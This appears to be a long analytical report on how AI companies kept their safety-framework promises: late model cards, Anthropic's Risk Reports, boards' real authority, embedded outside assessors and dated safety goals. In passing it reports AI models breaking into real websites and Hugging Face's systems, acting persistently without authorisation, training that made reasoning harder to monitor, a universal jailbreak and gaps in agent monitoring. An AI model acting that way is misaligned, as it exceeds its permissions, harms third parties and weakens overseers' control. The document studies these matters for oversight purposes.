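Both sides are partly right. Anthropic tested Opus 4 before release and ruled out that it had reached the higher thresholds, which served much of the promise's purpose. But by 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before the release, Anthropic had replaced the promise in its policy with a looser one, to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards.

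"Changed before it applied" is the best label, although the margin was really less than seven weeks because the original deadline fell during training. Anthropic's main version history did not list the promise's removal, which was shown only in a marked-up copy linked from the same page.

### Safety documents that came late in 2025

Companies usually describe a new model's abilities, limits and safety tests in a document called a model card or system card. In 2025, three companies released well-known products without one.

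| Product | Released | Safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days |

#### Google and the meaning of "preview"

A week after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that its documentation was "forthcoming". A six-page model card appeared two weeks later. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager", according to Fortune. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments.

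Critics pointed to the voluntary pledges that companies made at the White House in July 2023 and to an international code of conduct from that October. Google's safety framework did not contain these commitments, and even its 2026 version only aims to share relevant information. The White House pledge called for reports on significant new models but set no deadline. A model card published three weeks after a model's public release therefore doesn't clearly break the pledge's wording, though it defeats much of its purpose.

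Google could also say that the release was only a preview. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report after the model series became "generally available". It published a longer report in late June. Fortune (2025) counted this as months after the full release, but Google did not take the model out of preview until June, so on Google's terms the report was on time. However, millions of people can use a preview, and calling a model a preview does not make it less capable.

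The first version of the card also promised further reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". Google posted an updated card on 9 May, and its passage on future reports no longer included that sentence.

In August, a group of British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. Google replied that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. But by its own account, Google gave the institute this model only after the March release.

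#### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it was not a frontier model. The next day it published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework and said it would continue to report its findings with each frontier model release. The two statements are consistent, but OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier and therefore which ones it has to report on, just as Google does by deciding which releases count as a "preview".

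xAI missed a clearer date. Companies that signed up at the Seoul summit were to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI published a draft on 10 February that applied only to future models not yet in development, and said it planned to publish a revised version within three months. The revised version came out on 20 August, more than three months after that deadline. Because xAI had only announced a plan, it missed an intention rather than breaching a binding rule. But few statements in this record are as easy to check, and nobody could dispute that the date had passed.

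xAI published the Grok 4 model card on the same day as the framework, six weeks after it released the model. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, people deciding whether to use the model during those six weeks could not see the results. xAI had no final framework in force at the launch, so it had no binding clause to breach.

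Fortune also reported that critics faulted Meta's safety report on its Llama 4 models for being short and lacking detail.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports in 2026

Anthropic promised in February 2026 to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It published the first that month, under a new policy that took effect on 24 February, and the second on 14 August, at least ten days before the six-month deadline. The policy also requires each report to cover events up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. The August report covered events up to 15 July, exactly 30 days before it came out, so Anthropic met both requirements. The next report is not due until February 2027.

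The policy's other deadlines depend on events, and Anthropic may have missed one in the spring. Version 3.0 already required the company to publish a separate analysis when it "publicly" deployed a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model was riskier.

Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February. It announced the model on 7 April and published an alignment risk update the same day, on whether the model might take dangerous actions on its own. By then some outside partners had been using the model for several weeks. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the partners' access probably counted as a public deployment under Anthropic's policy, in which case the update was late.

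It is disputed whether the duty on public deployments covered Mythos Preview. The best argument that it didn't is that "public" ordinarily means open to members of the public, and Mythos Preview was not. However, the April announcement was not a public deployment either, and Anthropic cited the duty in its system card when explaining why it was publishing the update. One commenter suggested that staff might have copied or drafted that passage before plans changed, which is possible.

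The post's conclusion about the 30-day duty is less certain. Although 42 days passed after internal use began, the 30-day period starts only when Anthropic determines that a model is riskier. The update rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", which does not settle whether the increase was significant. The policy has changed several times since then, but the current version still does not define "publicly deploy" or specify when Anthropic must make the determination.

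The post's author doubts that such details matter much to the risk of catastrophe, but thinks they are still evidence about the company, because a company that cannot follow a simple checklist is less likely to get harder decisions right.

#### Outside reviews

Anthropic has had outsiders review its reports more often than its policy requires. In the initial pilot, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by undermining human control. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic gave it an unredacted version.

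METR then reviewed part of the first Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* on 8 May, in two versions because Anthropic planned to revise the report. The second version took the planned changes into account and still concluded: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The review shows what a reviewer can add, because Anthropic had met its duty to publish the report, and readers who checked only for that would not have learned that the argument was weak.

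METR also reviewed parts of the August report. None of these reviews was required, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for one. But in July, Anthropic described Risk Reports on its website as "subject to review by independent external parties". Readers could easily take that as a stronger guarantee than the policy gives.

#### The annual compliance review

Anthropic's policy has required a roughly annual outside review of the company's procedural compliance since October 2024, so the first should have taken place by about the end of 2025. No such review appears in the log of policy updates that Anthropic kept from October 2024 to May 2026. But the policy doesn't require the company to publish the result or announce that the review happened, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has complied.

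### Reports on other companies' 2026 models

OpenAI sets itself no deadline for publishing test results, but it published a safety overview and a full system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day it released the model. It included unwelcome findings, such as Astra's written reasoning being harder to monitor than its predecessor's. It has since published a system card for GPT-6.2.

xAI did worse. Its July launch of Grok 4.5 without the usual safety document, which broke no clause of its framework, came a year after the same thing had happened with Grok 4.

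Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks make it hard to tell whether a report is late. Google DeepMind only aims to share information, and Meta's "in a timely manner" could mean the day of the release or weeks later. A fixed number of days would be easy for Meta to set and would let anyone check whether a report was on time.

### Did companies keep these duties because they were cheap?

Whether a report can delay a launch explains part of the record. A Risk Report takes a lot of staff time, but it doesn't delay a product because it isn't tied to any launch. If a model card due on launch day isn't ready, the company must delay the launch or publish the card late. In that situation, the reporting duty works like a small prohibition on launching. Google, OpenAI and xAI all launched anyway, much as critics of voluntary rules would expect.

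However, the delay needed would often have been short, and OpenAI published its card for Astra on launch day, which suggests that a company can avoid the delay by planning ahead.

Whether outsiders can see a missed promise probably matters too. Reporters noticed the missing Gemini card within days, and Google published it a week after Fortune's story of 9 April. That could be a coincidence, but it fits Karnofsky's idea that embarrassment can partly substitute for a binding rule. Embarrassment did not work as quickly on xAI. Nobody outside Anthropic could notice that its testers had left out standard techniques. Anthropic's annual compliance review should take little effort, but the company's log has no record of one.

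Duties that take little effort also tend to be visible, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Publishing a full outside review before every release would be a useful test, because it would take a lot of effort and be public, but none of these companies has promised to do it.

### What a punctual report can miss

The February Risk Report was on time and rated the risk from Anthropic's models as very low. But from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's August disclosure. Outside vendors had hired the roughly 50,000 people with access, who generated about 133 million exchanges. Many of those vendors did not screen well enough to stop even the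 less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for.

The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find the problem without going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic later had a model search all the messages people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

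The gap therefore probably caused no harm, but Anthropic's February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its February rating from "very low" to "low". Because of the gap, it may also have breached the ASL-3 standard, which relied on these classifiers. The policy allowed exemptions for trusted users, but these users' employers had barely screened them, so it is hard to call them trusted.

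Anthropic disclosed a second problem in its April update on Mythos Preview. A technical error had exposed about 8% of the model's written reasoning to the system that assigns rewards during training. A model rewarded or penalised for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would make monitors that read it less reliable. The error also affected Opus 4.6, whose sabotage report had come out in February. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for letting such mistakes recur, but thanks it for reporting them.

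Redactions can hide things the company does know. Before publishing the August report, Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents and had it review a draft of the section on misalignment. The model had an obvious conflict of interest, and the review took only 24 minutes. Even so, the review criticised one passage as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that could have been described in more general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them but, according to The Next Web, kept the redaction.

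Mowshowitz was sceptical of Risk Reports until the August one changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report* he welcomes how much alarming information Anthropic chose to disclose, which supports the argument that companies will be more candid if a report cannot block a release. He is less convinced by Anthropic's assurance that monitoring would catch a seriously misaligned model. Anthropic had run a test in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites three times, and it noticed only when it reviewed old records after OpenAI's incidents. Anthropic also wrote that discovering the classifier gap made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

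## Did the people and bodies given authority use it?

A decision right is tested when its holder disagrees with the people running the business. Such disagreements usually happen in private, so there is much less evidence about decision rights than about prohibitions or reports. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model after its researchers raised concerns, but it is unclear which body decided this. In 2023 OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, but it could not uphold the dismissal. For most other people and bodies with authority under a framework, outsiders can't tell whether they never objected or objected in private.

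### Formal authority and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). A person can have formal authority without real authority because the person with the right to decide often knows less than the person making the proposal.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects or none. The projects look alike at first, and some would be disastrous. Each person can put effort into studying the projects, and then learns either what all of them are worth or nothing. The boss can always overrule the subordinate. If her research succeeded, she picks her own favourite. If it didn't, she does best to accept the subordinate's proposal, since a project she chose blindly might be a disaster and the two of them want at least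 partly the same things. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the boss has the formal right to decide.

If the boss becomes informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate effectively decides with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. Suppose a company's managers always understand their own model, while the board learns enough to judge only one release in five. The managers then effectively decide four out of five releases, although the board could have reversed any of those decisions.

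Bosses lose real authority when they have too many decisions to study, too little time for each one, or when several of them must agree before any can intervene. Aghion and Tirole give the example of company directors who get involved only when the annual report reaches them and usually have to rubber-stamp it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is in a similar position when it sees a Risk Report that the executives have already approved, and so is OpenAI's board if it first hears of a problem after a launch.

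By the same reasoning, advisory bodies may have more power than their formal role suggests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can only make recommendations, but if the chief executive has no time to check its reasoning, its recommendation may in practice be the decision.

The assumption that an uninformed boss will approve a proposal because she expects to gain from it on average fits safety decisions badly. A safety board could refuse anything it had not had time to understand, but this works only if the company needs its approval in advance. At OpenAI, a release can go ahead unless the board steps in.

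In the model, a boss's formal authority can also reduce what she learns when her aims differ enough from her subordinate's, because the subordinate worries about how she will use the information. Managers who expect an independent safety body to veto a launch have a similar reason to tell it less. A body with a veto therefore needs sources of information that the managers don't control.

### OpenAI's researchers, advisers and directors

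The clearest case of a safety objection changing an OpenAI launch is GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was delaying the model because its researchers had raised concerns, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this version "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

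Researchers who have no say over releases under the framework therefore seem to have had real authority in this case. The case is weaker evidence about the framework's own bodies, because Jain discussed the model but not how the company reached its decision. The SAG may have recommended the delay, or the chief executive may have responded directly to the researchers. OpenAI had another reason to look careful that week, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

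OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to assess every covered release, so the group has presumably made a recommendation on each of OpenAI's recent models, including GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI does not have to publish those recommendations or reveal whether leadership followed them, so outsiders may not be able to tell if a model was launched against the group's advice. Employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation, which suggests that OpenAI already keeps a record it could publish.

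#### The board in 2023 and since

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 had undisputed formal authority, but staff undid their decision by threatening to leave. Aghion and Tirole mention a variant of their model that covers this case, in which subordinates can quit if the boss's choice would hurt them badly. The episode is poor evidence about whether a narrower veto would hold, because safety was apparently only part of the reason for the dismissal, and staff might not react so drastically to a board that merely delayed a model. Later directors probably still learned from it how damaging a confrontation can be.

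OpenAI's nonprofit foundation still controls the company, under an agreement OpenAI made with California's attorney general in October 2025. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page by critics of how the company has carried out that agreement, counts 11 directors on the foundation's board. All but two also sit on the for-profit company's board, which the critics call a structural conflict of interest. If they are right, better information alone would not make the board an effective check, because directors who want much the same as the managers have little reason to overrule them.

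One of the two exceptions is Paul Christiano, the early advocate of firm thresholds, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026. The critics think OpenAI did only the minimum the agreement required, and they suspect a public relations motive because the appointment came soon after the Hugging Face incident. Even so, a director who has spent years on AI safety can understand a safety report much faster than a newcomer, so has a better chance of real authority.

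The agreement also requires the foundation to give its Safety and Security Committee proper staff and resources. In November 2025 a coalition called Not For Private Gain doubted that a handful of part-time directors could do the committee's job. Their concern was that the directors would have too much work, which more formal powers would not solve.

#### Who supplies the evidence

Both the SAG and the committee depend on tests that other people run. The same campaign page lists four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and, just before the Hugging Face incident, Preparedness.

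Dissolving a team doesn't necessarily end its work, since the staff may run the same tests elsewhere in the company. OpenAI has kept publishing detailed system cards since then. But a separate team can probably stand by an unwelcome result more easily than the same people could inside a product group. Caputo's proposal to protect safety staff from removal might therefore have to cover whole teams as well as individuals.

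Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the three wrote to the company's safety oversight groups, warning that communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. Korbak wrote that the company told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

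OpenAI denied that it fired the three AI safety researchers over safety concerns or for speaking out. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information."

Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, other employees may now tell evaluators less, and evaluators and oversight committees depend heavily on what staff tell them. The letter also brought a dispute with management to bodies that are supposed to be able to disagree with management. A published reply from one of these bodies would be rare direct evidence of how they use their position.

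### Anthropic's Trust and its reporting channels

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has used its power to elect directors. The share of the board it elects was due to grow anyway, so its use of that power isn't a sign that it disagreed with the executives.

The Trust's role under the safety policy is newer. On 29 April 2026 Anthropic gave it the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, and made regular briefings of the trustees a formal requirement. The briefings may matter most in practice, because trustees who don't know about a problem won't think to ask for a review of it. But management chooses what to tell the trustees in the briefings, so a review by someone they had approved would give them an independent source.

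The Trust did not ask for any of METR's published reviews, but it can also request private ones, so it could have used this power without outsiders knowing. If it had rejected a reviewer Anthropic proposed, that might not have become public either. Anthropic's log of policy updates lists no use of these powers up to 26 May, but the powers were only four weeks old by then, and the log mostly records changes to the policy's text.

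Staff have a different kind of authority, since a report from an employee obliges Anthropic to investigate. The company revised its policy on reporting noncompliance in February 2026 and published the new version on 24 March. The revision added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might breach the safety policy. Many employees could use the informal route, because someone who notices a problem often won't know whether it counts as a breach. But an answer to an informal question may leave less of a record than an investigation would.

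The log contains no record of anyone using these channels either. A count of reports would be hard to interpret, since zero could mean that everyone followed the policy or that staff were afraid to complain. The number of reports that led to an investigation, and the number of those investigations that led to a change, would be more useful. Anthropic published four lapses from its own review in 2024, so it could presumably do the same for lapses that employees report.

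Anthropic's voluntary delays in November 2026 don't test any of these rights, because the chief executive already wanted to slow down and nobody needed to overrule him. The delays would be better evidence about the Trust or the Responsible Scaling Officer if Anthropic said whether either had pressed for them.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Outsiders know even less about who decides to hold back a model at these three companies. Google DeepMind and xAI don't identify their decision-makers, so if either company held one back, it would be hard to tell who made the decision.

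Meta names two deciders, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, but the Chief AI Officer supervises the Director. The most informative case would be one in which the Director wanted to stop a model that the Chief AI Officer wanted to release. The public might never hear about such a case, because Meta has promised preparedness reports for its major releases, and a blocked model would not need one.

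In early 2026, Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in giving an outside group, METR, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. xAI did not take part. The exercise was about the risk that AI agents inside these companies might be misaligned. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

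### Outsiders admitted by consent

Outside evaluators normally have only the authority a company grants them by agreement, and none of those discussed here could stop a release. Their influence depends on what they can find out and what they are allowed to publish.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. The institute could not verify the final version of the safeguards, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account. The institute seems to have prompted a repair but had no say over whether it was good enough.

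That summer, OpenAI gave deeper access to one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, who spent three weeks testing how it monitors its internal AI agents and found gaps (Rein and Kaufman, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). OpenAI later told METR that it had patched the gaps affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not checked this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

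Constantin reported that in August OpenAI also made its new monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The review probably contributed little to that decision, because the Hugging Face incident had already given OpenAI a strong reason to act. The patches are better evidence of the review's influence, since OpenAI acted on specific problems that two people with no formal power had pointed out.

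#### The embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026, after a similar pledge by Anthropic, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Later that month OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, including one that gives it time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names the first four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

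Apollo Research is studying whether models might covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within agreed limits. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks a lot like contract work.

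The terms for publishing have become more generous since June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement.

| Assessment | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post |
| Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
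| Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Transluce writes that its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like". Mowshowitz agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, though he is glad that OpenAI started it voluntarily and with credible partners. He also noticed that OpenAI linked the programme to its White House Accord commitments and did not mention the pledge.

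Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

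Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours but also lets the company withhold confirmation of an awkward fact. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused and explain how this limited its conclusions.

The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models is harder to defend, because the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was unreleased. A public report that covers only released models could leave out the most worrying evidence. However, the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

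That may be the most valuable term in the agreement, because it will give a few part-time directors a detailed account that doesn't come from management, on a subject they would struggle to investigate themselves. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. Only the full board can reverse a decision, but the committee would know which decisions to bring to it.

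OpenAI still has considerable control, since it approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce accepts no payment, but it hopes to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027, which could give it a reason to be tactful. However, it has promised to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

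### Telling an unused right from an undisclosed one

The companies could do much the same for their own safety bodies. OpenAI might publish, for example, that the SAG assessed twelve releases in a year and recommended changes to four, and that leadership rejected one recommendation. Anthropic could publish how many reviews the Trust requested, including private ones. If the Trust requested none, publishing that would at least let readers know that it hadn't used its right, rather than leave them wondering whether it had done so privately.

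A year without a reversal would still be little evidence of whether a board was fairly attentive or hardly knew what was going on. In a simple version of Aghion and Tirole's model, suppose the managers always understand their own product, and the board would agree with them nine times out of ten if it understood the product too. A board that understands half of all releases then reverses about 5% of them, and its chance of reversing none in a year of twelve independent releases is 0.95¹², or about 54%. A board that understands only a tenth of releases reverses 1%, and its chance of reversing none is about 89%.

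Records of how each decision was made would help more than a count of vetoes. The useful details are how long before the launch the body received the evidence, who supplied it, and whether the body asked for more. A board that received a 200-page report the evening before a release would have little real authority, whatever powers the framework gave it.

Counting vetoes can also understate a body's influence. Managers who expect the SAG to object may fix the problem before they submit the model, so a respected group might never need to oppose a launch formally. Detecting this would require a record of the managers' first plan as well as the final decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues' test counts how many decisions changed after a challenge, so it would miss changes managers made to avoid one.

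Companies would object that such records contain trade secrets and details useful to attackers. They could publish totals, or delay the details until a model is no longer new. A harder problem is that companies required to publish their disagreements might start settling them in conversation, so that the written record showed little disagreement. That would be more difficult if an outside reviewer could interview members of these bodies in private. Anthropic's annual compliance review could include such interviews, with questions about what the trustees had requested and received.

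## Were the stated goals and expectations met?

Anthropic set itself eight dated goals in February 2026. It has met four, including a hard one, and retired another after partly missing it. The other three are not yet due. OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold, but it didn't. It also seems to have fallen well short of an older pledge to give a fifth of its computing power to alignment research.

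### How far anyone can check an intention

A goal is easiest to check when it has a date and a success test, because anyone can look at the result on that date. An undated goal is harder to check because it has no deadline to miss. For example, Anthropic has written that "in the future" it will work to extend its checks on training data to internal models used for high-stakes work, and it could truthfully repeat that for years.

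An expectation is a forecast, so a company can get it wrong without having neglected anything. But some expectations in safety frameworks are about what the company itself will do. OpenAI expected to update its framework by the time a Critical model arrived, and this was more like a goal because OpenAI decides when to make the update. That deadline is hard to plan for, but it is easy to check afterwards whether OpenAI met it.

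Expressions of value are the hardest to check. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that its ability to understand, align and secure its models "must stay ahead" of their capabilities. Critics can cite this statement against the company, but it includes no date or measure they could use to show that OpenAI had fallen behind.

A goal can have a deadline and still be easy to meet. Anthropic (2026) plans either to publish proposals on how governments could address the speed of AI development by 15 January 2027 or to explain by then why it decided not to. It will miss this goal only if it does neither.

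### What happened to Anthropic's goals

The Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic's list of nonbinding safety targets, began with eight goals. Five were no longer on the list by 19 October 2026. Anthropic keeps the original wording of those five in an archive, *Previous goals* (2026), so readers can compare what it planned with what it did. The table also includes two projects that grew out of the first goal.

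| Goal | Target date | Anthropic's confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Anthropic had started two by 2 April |
| Plan and cost a prototype of work under extreme security | 15 May, later 30 September | None given | "Broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that ties outputs to a set of model weights | 30 September | None given | Achieved, by Anthropic's account |
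| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April | High | Finished on 29 March |
| Publish ambitious policy proposals | 1 July | None given | Anthropic considered it met by 8 July |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October | Moderate, but high for some parts | Partly met, then retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as all bug bounty participants | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

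#### The security projects

The first goal required Anthropic only to choose some projects, start them and set further goals. One of the two projects it chose was a small-scale trial of how its staff would work under extreme security, for instance on isolated networks, and how much this would reduce their productivity. By 15 May, Anthropic was to finish an inventory of the necessary components, with a rough analysis of costs and timelines.

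Ten days before that date, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September because it wanted to put resources into a broader effort to harden its systems. It had warned from the start that it might give the project lower priority, and the broader effort may well have done more for safety. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a deadline moved because priorities changed or because the work was running late.

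In October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the plan. It had compiled the inventory and run work in prototype environments, but had not concentrated on physical security, which was also part of the plan. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two, but by October it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon. If the project helped change Anthropic's view, it achieved more than its modest target required.

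The other project was meant to show that an output came from a particular set of weights, so that Anthropic could tell if an attacker had tampered with a model. The company built a prototype and now signs all its internal model traffic. The signing has exposed one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic called the technique "provable inference" but dropped the name because it now thinks it can get high assurance in other ways too.

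#### The Constitution goal

Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's public description of how it wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic aimed to keep the text current, check training data against it, and assess more systematically whether the models followed it.

Anthropic loosened part of this goal in July, though it called the change a clarification. It had planned to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes. Under the new wording, the 90 days begin when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the changed text, so it can train models on a revised Constitution for some time before publishing it.

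By the October target date, Anthropic had kept the text up to date and made interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, a regular part of its assessments. It had also tested its arguments that its models are aligned, partly with models it had deliberately made misaligned, but not "as extensively as we had intended". This shortfall was surprising because Anthropic had expressed high confidence in the parts of its alignment assessments that did not involve interpretability, including this testing, and only moderate confidence in the interpretability work.

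It also stopped running the check on training data routinely, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That is a reasonable ground for dropping it, but the finding offers limited reassurance. The check looked for glaring inconsistencies that Claude could detect, so it would have missed problems Claude couldn't recognise.

Anthropic retired the goal eighteen days after it was due and said it wanted to think about which alignment goals work best. It has not yet set a new one, though it still plans to keep the public Constitution up to date.

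#### How Anthropic judged the jailbreak goal

In February Anthropic set out to build an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It called this a research problem whose progress was hard to predict, but finished almost three months early.

For the test, it compared an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

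The system's lead on all eight questions was probably not luck. If the system and the humans were equally good, this would happen only about once in 256 tries. This calculation counts questions rather than the 24 results, because the results reuse the same eight questions and so are not independent.

It is a little less clear whether the system passed the test Anthropic set in February. The best submission on each question is a fair measure of the group's peak performance, but it doesn't show how varied the group's submissions are. A hundred people might find a wider range of jailbreaks than one system does, which matters because a defender has to block every one. The goal also covered chemical weapons, while the comparison used biological ones.

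Anthropic built the system, ran the bounties, chose the comparison and judged the result. In its short account, it does not explain how it scored the submissions or whether the system had learned from earlier human submissions. It plans to publish more detail, which would let outsiders examine both points. Even so, this is the clearest case in the Roadmap of a company setting itself a hard safety goal and reaching it.

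#### What is still open

Three of the original goals remain. By 1 January 2027 Anthropic aims to have a system that investigates misuse with little or no human help, and central records of all its critical AI development that AI searches for threats. By July 2027 it wants to complete most of a long list of security improvements. It widened that goal in October to cover its data centres, so not every revision has made the Roadmap easier to meet.

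Anthropic also expects to have achieved "most" of its goals by the time AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. It thought AI might reach that point as soon as early 2027, but on 10 November 2026 it told investors that it had already met its policy's closely related threshold for automated research. By then it had finished the security projects, the policy proposals and the jailbreak system, but not the automated investigations or the central records, and it had retired the Constitution goal. Whether it had achieved "most" of its goals by that date depends on how they are counted.

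### The update that OpenAI expected to make

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update its Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached that level. Almost sixteen months later, on 7 August 2026, it first raised the possibility that Astra was Critical. On 18 August it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

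OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September under the April 2025 thresholds, and no new version had appeared by early December. It therefore did not meet its expectation, whichever date is used for when Astra reached Critical.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, but that document did not change the Preparedness Framework, so it doesn't count as the missing update.

A better defence is that OpenAI did much of the necessary thinking without putting it in the framework. It had said that its approach to Critical models would have to withstand malicious people, inside or outside the company, and misaligned models. The safeguards it described for Astra covered misuse and misalignment, but it did not discuss malicious insiders separately. An updated framework would also have applied to the next model as well as to Astra.

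OpenAI had reasons to start early. Soon after version 2 came out, Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and Astra reached the next threshold less than seven months later. When progress speeds up, a deadline tied to a capability arrives sooner, and the people who would write the update are likely to be busiest.

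### A fifth of the computing power

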